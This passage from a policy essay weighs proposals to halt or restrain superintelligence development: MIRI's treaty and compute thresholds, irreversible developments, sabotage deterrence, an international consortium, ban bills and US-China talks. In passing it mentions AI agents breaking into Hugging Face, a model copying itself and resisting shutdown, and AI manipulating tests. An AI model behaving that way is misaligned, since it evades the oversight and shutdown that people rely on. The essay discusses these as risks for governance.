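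They are also unsure how long the agreement would last. A member might run a secret project, and leaders who suspected one might decide it was safer to build superintelligence themselves. A member that wanted to leave would have to give 12 months' notice and cooperate while the others made sure it could not build superintelligence afterwards. A great power that had already decided to race seems unlikely to do that.

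The consensus rule adds a weakness. If algorithms improved suddenly, the head of the technical body could lower the thresholds at once, but only for thirty days. After that, either the United States or China could veto the change, and a government with a secret lead in the new algorithms would have good reason to do so.

The proposed thresholds are already out of date. Scher and colleagues set the strict one somewhat below the 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the state of the art in mid-2025. Even at the lowest of the estimates given earlier, a threefold yearly fall in the computation needed for a given capability, developers can now match DeepSeek-V3 with about 10²⁴ FLOP. Negotiators would therefore need to update the thresholds before signing an agreement.

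The research ban is supposed to slow this erosion. If progress slowed to a tenth of its usual rate, which would fit Scher's guess about how far research effort would fall, an erosion that now takes two years would take 20. A long halt therefore depends much more on the ban than on the exact threshold, and the ban is the part inspectors would find hardest to check.

Scher and colleagues want the halt to last as long as necessary, potentially for decades. Governments might lift it once alignment researchers had a record of solving problems over several years and experts agreed that their methods worked. Scher and colleagues think a halt of about five years might reduce the risk substantially, but they do not want to rely on that. They also reject the idea that AI could solve alignment during a short pause, because early systems may not be good enough at the research and more capable ones may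 not be safe to use for it.

### The Collingridge dilemma

The case for acting before the danger is certain depends on the fourth premise, that the ability to impose limits shrinks as machines improve. The British scholar David Collingridge described the general problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it cheaply but do not yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much depends on it that change has become slow and expensive. His example was the car. A British royal commission in the 1900s thought the most serious problem was the dust cars raised from unpaved roads. By the time pollution and congestion were obvious, people had built cities around driving.

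AI already shows signs of becoming entrenched in this way. Frudd (2026) reports in *Bessent* that Trump, after meeting President Xi Jinping in November 2026, accepted that some regulation might be reasonable, but "not if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value". The same rules would have destroyed far less value five years earlier, when investors had committed much less money.

The dilemma by itself supports only the weak form of the fourth premise. Late change is difficult, but governments eventually got lead out of petrol and CFCs out of refrigerators. AI also has an advantage over cars because its faults appeared early. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did limited damage, and their attack was a warning to everyone while frontier training still needed enormous data centres.

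Collingridge advised preferring decisions that people can reverse, since nobody can predict all the harms. For AI, that means finding out which developments people could not reverse.

### Fifteen ways to lose the option

In an August 2026 analysis, Barnett identifies fifteen developments that could make a regime much like the one in MIRI's treaty unworkable before governments decide they want it. The developments fall into four groups.

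| Group | Reversible | Difficult to reverse | Almost impossible to reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control of hardware | States learn to fool the monitoring of chips | Governments lose track of existing chips; they lose track of new ones | |
| Training thresholds | | Training spreads over many small sites; restrictions on research fail | Algorithms keep improving; new methods or longer reasoning need less training |
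| Dangerous models | | | Someone trains one; someone releases one; one spreads by itself |
| Politics | AI companies gain too much influence; states refuse inspections; nobody will punish violators | Society comes to depend on AI; geopolitics changes | |

The developments in the last column involve knowledge or files, and nobody can make everyone forget a training method or return every copy of a model. Those in the first column mostly involve decisions that people could change next year. Barnett considers the refusal of inspections reversible, though sceptics often treat it as final. So far the evidence shows only that governments have not yet accepted inspectors, which is a much smaller obstacle than if they never would.

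These ratings are Barnett's judgement alone, and they do not cover how likely each development is. The links between the developments are more informative. Eight of the other fourteen, including lost chips, better algorithms and refused inspections, can lead directly to someone training a catastrophically dangerous model. Once such a model exists, limiting training is no longer enough, and governments have to control who runs it.

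### Why deletion cannot be proved

If a government tried to correct that mistake by ordering the developer to delete the model, the developer could obey completely and still be unable to convince a rival state that it had. Training leaves many copies of the weights, and the developer could have moved one to a disk before inspectors arrived. Even perfect logs from the training computers would not rule this out, because of the side channels mentioned earlier.

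Proving that no copy of a dangerous model exists requires searching everywhere a copy could be. Barnett therefore wants governments to monitor what the developer runs from the moment such a model appears, and warns that even this may be too late.

A model that could copy itself to new servers and resist shutdown would be even harder to remove. Barnett cites a RAND report on extreme responses, such as shutting down the global internet or setting off electromagnetic pulses high in the atmosphere to disable electronics. Some data centres are shielded against such pulses, so even the pulses might fail.

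Dangerous models may already exist by Barnett's definition, which is a serious problem for the timing of a halt. The definition covers both AI that could directly cause a catastrophe and AI that could substantially help to build such a system. Barnett's plan would let people keep running today's models on the assumption that none of them qualifies. But OpenAI's agents were already doing a great deal of its research by September 2026. If that counts as substantial help, a limit on new training would leave the most important models running. A halt that started now would probably also have to restrict AI research done by existing frontier models, at least inside the companies that own them.

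That would be harder than a limit on training but not hopeless. The leading companies keep their best models on their own computers, and inspectors could watch the large sites where thousands of copies do research together. Publishing the weights of such a model would mostly eliminate this option.

### Keeping a later halt possible

Barnett recommends five measures that would let governments keep the option of a halt without committing them to one:

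- Find existing AI chips, and encourage small buyers to rent computing power from large data centres instead of owning chips.
- Keep chip production concentrated, and sell manufacturing equipment only to places likely to accept inspections later.
- Pay for monitoring equipment that can tell training from inference and withstand attack by a state.
- Make AI companies report capabilities, incidents and stocks of hardware, and protect employees who report problems.
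- Start exchanging information with rivals, such as the locations of large data centres.

Most of these measures cost little compared with a halt, and several are useful even to people who never want a halt. A government that knows where advanced chips are can also enforce export controls and respond faster to an accident. Monitoring equipment is the most urgent because it takes years to develop, and without it a government that wanted a halt might have to switch chips off completely.

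The export controls in the second measure keep chip-making in few hands for now, but they also give China a reason to build a separate industry. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that Chinese buyers were ordering few of the Nvidia chips they could still get, as China tried to develop its own, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Bessent thinks China is probably many years behind. Still, a second supply chain outside American control would give inspectors more to cover. The controls also make the diplomacy in the fifth measure harder.

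A company could comply with all five measures and still train a catastrophically dangerous model next month, so governments should not treat them as restraint. The measures preserve the option to halt only if somebody is prepared to use it in time, and Barnett admits that there may be no clear signal of when to do so.

### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Some strategists want to restrain the race without a signed agreement between rivals. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, proposed this in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They argue that no great power would let a rival build a machine that could dominate it. The threatened state would start with sabotage, perhaps by corrupting a training run, then openly attack the data centre's computers or power supply, and finally use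 missiles. They call the result "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The expectation of such attacks should deter every state from rushing to build superintelligence.

Deterrence requires neither trust nor a treaty, so it avoids the hardest political step. But each state must know what the others are building and judge when an attack is justified. Suppose a government expects to lose 100 units if a rival succeeds, and 30 from an attack and the retaliation that follows. If the attack is sure to work, it is worthwhile once the rival's chance of success exceeds 30%. If the attack has only a 50% chance of working, the threshold is 60%.

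No intelligence service can estimate the chance that an AI project will become dangerous to within 30 percentage points, because even AI companies cannot predict what their next model will be able to do. One government may therefore bomb a project that its owner believes is harmless, while another waits too long to act. Nuclear deterrence is more stable partly because everyone can recognise a missile launch, whereas an AI improving itself inside a data centre looks much like one answering customers.

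Sabotage can destroy chips and delay a training run, but, like deletion, it can't remove copies of the weights stored elsewhere or methods that researchers have learned. It would therefore have to happen before the dangerous model existed, when the case for war is least certain.

MIRI's treaty also permits force as a last resort, so it is closer to deterrence than it seems. Under the treaty, states agree on the limit beforehand, inspectors look for violations, and members try other measures before they attack. This lets a state show that it is innocent, which it would badly need to do under a policy of deterrence. Inspections and agreed limits would therefore make deterrence safer too.

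According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, Wang, who now leads AI at Meta, has since argued that people would struggle to keep control of a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than they are. Wang wants AI researchers to depart from their "default path" but still expects superintelligence to arrive. Deterrence can at best gain time, because it provides neither a safe way to build superintelligence nor a shared decision not to build it.

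### One international project

A third approach would let a single organisation build advanced AI on behalf of many countries and forbid everyone else to do so. *Multinational AGI Consortium* (2023), by Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis, proposes one version. Member states would fund the consortium and share the benefits, and its researchers would put safety first because they would have no competitors. Narrow AI would remain legal everywhere.

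A consortium that replaced national projects would remove the race more completely than a treaty that only limits everyone. Countries that gave up their own projects would get a share in a better one in return. But a mistake by the consortium would affect the whole world, and there would be no competitor to expose it. Its members would also fight over who directed it, because whoever controlled it would hold a great deal of power.

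The failure of the Baruch Plan is a discouraging precedent. Under this 1946 American proposal, an international authority would have controlled dangerous nuclear work. The Soviet Union rejected it, partly because the Americans would have kept their bombs until the system was running. China could object for a similar reason if American companies kept their best models while the consortium was being set up.

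A single project also needs nearly everything that a halt needs. Enforcing the ban on outside projects requires the same chip tracking and inspections, so a consortium does not remove the need for verification. Scher and colleagues put the halt first and suggest that a carefully monitored international project might be one of the conditions for ending it. That order makes sense if nobody yet knows how to align a superintelligence, because an international team would not know either.

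### Calls for a ban

According to Axios, Senator Bernie Sanders was the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence. The bill by Sanders and Casar would make that ban permanent and pause all advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. Some employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill. The Los Angeles Times reported that Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking in a private capacity, told the Associated Press that the present course would most likely end in an "existential catastrophe".

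The bill would also make it US policy to seek agreements against superintelligence everywhere, according to Sen. Bernie Sanders' office (*Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*). This clause probably matters more than the prison terms. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the US halted without China, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in only about six months. If both countries stopped but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next competitor would probably take a couple of years to catch up.

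Another clause requires the new department to supervise the destruction of any superintelligence already built. Inspectors could watch a company wipe its computers, but for the reasons given above they could not confirm that no copy remained, so the ban would have to prevent anyone from building a superintelligence in the first place.

Miotti, who now runs the campaign group ControlAI, argued for an international prohibition in Persuasion in June 2026. The argument relies on the narrow supply chain for chips and the huge power needs of data centres, which make violations visible for now. Member countries would use export controls, sanctions and shared intelligence against anyone who violated it. Miotti points out that people also doubted nuclear agreements, and that nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. This supports the argument less than it seems to, because fear of retaliation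 may explain the absence of nuclear war at least as well as the treaties do.

Support for a ban crosses party lines. Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump, and Susan Rice, a national security adviser under Obama, backed the 2025 call for a prohibition, and more than 150 lawmakers in Britain and Canada have asked for binding limits. *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026) repeated the call for a prohibition three months later, on the day Sanders and Casar introduced their bill. These efforts have not yet produced a law in any country that builds frontier models.

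### Where diplomacy stands

At the UN General Assembly in September 2026, Trump said that the United States "totally rejects" any attempt to build a "globalist scheme" to control AI (Borenstein 2026, *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?*). Secretary-General António Guterres had just called for "responsible pacing". Leaders of more than 20 countries had asked for binding safety measures, but neither the United States nor China signed their appeal (Gulf News, *Trump brands global AI rules a 'globalist scheme' in UN address*). A new global agency with American support therefore looks very unlikely while Trump is president.

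Days after Trump's speech, the United States and China set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are almost identical except that the American one calls the technology "super intelligence". On 10 November, Bessent said the dialogue would include sharing methods for testing models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

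An incident channel could prevent a war. Suppose runaway agents from an American company broke into the control system of a Chinese power station, much as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Without a quick and credible explanation, Chinese commanders might mistake the break-in for an American attack. But the channel would not stop such break-ins, and neither government has to report them.

When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, they agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI, according to Bessent. VOA notes that no written statement from the talks mentioned this agreement. The agreement is also vague, since a commander who approves whatever the machine recommends is still taking part. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, wants clearer limits because officers under the pressure of war may come to rely on such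 recommendations.

Trump said after the meeting that both leaders wanted "moderate regulations" for safety and would work on them together, but also that "whoever wins SI wins", according to Frudd. Three days before the summit, the US Commerce Department had tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips. Xi's language has been more cautious than Trump's. He said in Washington in September that AI should always remain "under human control", according to Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*. The statement doesn't commit China to anything specific, but American negotiators can quote it. The two leaders planned to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to UNN's *China and the US will open an "AI communication channel"*.

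MIRI suggests a path that makes it easier to judge how far this has come:

1. Both countries promise not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure, and each starts to track its own chips and research.
2. Their officials set up secure channels, disclose what their most capable systems can do, and announce large training runs in advance.
3. They negotiate limits on training and test inspection methods together.
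4. They turn the results into a treaty and bring in other countries.

The incident channel belongs to the second step, and the planned exchange of testing methods is a partial move toward that step. Advance notice of training runs, which would reveal much more, is still missing, as is most of the first step. The two governments are a long way from a halt, but they have begun with the same kind of contacts that came before earlier arms control agreements. MIRI's plan leaves the decisions to two countries, which is an advantage with an American president who dislikes global bodies. Persuading that president to let Chinese inspectors approve American training runs would be much harder.

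### A pact without trust

In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Shlomit Wagman (2026) of Harvard Kennedy School proposes that the two governments start with something narrower than a halt, by agreeing in advance on warning signs and on which work would slow or stop when one appeared. Wagman explains that they disagree about privacy, censorship and military power, but neither gains if AI escapes control or helps someone make a plague. Possible signs include a sharp rise in the share of AI research that AI does by itself, better attempts to manipulate tests, a sudden jump in chip use, and methods that make a model's behaviour harder for people to follow.

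An agreement that takes effect only if certain warning signs appear has an advantage over a fixed speed limit, because a government that doubts the danger can accept it believing the signs will never appear. It would give up nothing unless it turned out to be wrong. But most of these signs are visible only inside a company. If American evaluators saw one at an American company, Washington would have to slow its own industry based on evidence that Beijing could not see, and trust Beijing to do the same. The signs would also have to be precise enough that neither side could explain them away.

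Wagman accepts that verification will be imperfect and wants to deter cheating by making it "sufficiently detectable, and sufficiently costly". Wagman used to head Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, and countries with little trust in each other do follow common rules against money laundering. An international task force publishes the names of countries with weak controls, which makes banks elsewhere reluctant to deal with them. This works well against small economies that need foreign banks, but it would work less well against the world's two largest economies, which would have to enforce the rules on each other.

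### Benefits, surveillance and cheats

A halt would delay whatever good more capable AI could do. The treaty would keep today's models and allow narrow medical AI, but some benefits may come only from more capable general systems. Whether a halt is worthwhile depends on how many deaths superintelligence would prevent and how much the halt would lower the chance of extinction, as a rough calculation shows. About 60 million people die each year. On the very optimistic assumption that superintelligence would prevent all those deaths, a ten-year halt would lead to 600 million avoidable deaths, equal to about 7.5% of the people now alive. Counting only people now alive, the halt would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than 7.5 percentage points. If superintelligence would prevent only a tenth of the deaths, the threshold would be 0.75 percentage points.

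On the optimistic assumption, a thirty-year halt would have to lower the risk by more than 22 percentage points to be justified, which is impossible if the risk is only 10% to begin with. Someone who expects enormous benefits and counts only people alive today could therefore support a ten-year halt and oppose a thirty-year one. Anyone who also values future generations will accept a much longer delay, because extinction would prevent those generations from existing. The possible length of a halt therefore matters from the start of negotiations.

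The objection about surveillance is partly right, because a government could abuse the powers that inspectors would need. Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is more dangerous to freedom, because it could leave between one and ten people in control of the most powerful technology ever made. Their reply is fair if superintelligence is near and would obey its owners. Even then, the rules would need careful drafting, and the research restrictions in particular would need courts and published limits.

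Delaying a halt would make the surveillance more intrusive. If algorithms improve threefold each year, inspectors have to monitor clusters a third the size of the previous year's to keep the same assurance. The exemption for 16 H100s would shrink to a single chip after about two and a half years. According to MIRI, an H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most consumer hardware, so the limit would reach home computers after another one to two years. If algorithms improved tenfold each year, it would reach them in about two years in total. If there is to be a halt at all, people who dislike intrusive monitoring therefore have a reason to prefer an early one with a firm limit on research.

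Finally, critics fear that whoever broke a halt would take the lead. Scher and colleagues admit that the United States would give up its technological advantage. Someone violating the treaty in secret would have to work slowly on few chips, but an open violator could move very fast, because the treaty doesn't require the big data centres to be dismantled. A country that expelled the inspectors from a site with 100,000 H100s could complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about 23 days.

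The other side would still have its data centres, too. If it noticed the expulsion within a day and restarted its own work, the violator would have ended the agreement for only a day's lead. The danger is greater if the violator had secretly prepared a better method, because it could use the 23 days to pull ahead. Destroying the chips and closing the factories would lengthen the warning to perhaps a decade, but it would also take away the existing AI services that make the halt tolerable. A compromise would be to keep the largest sites divided into several parts, with inspectors controlling the connections between them, so that a country would need months of visible building work before it could start a large run.
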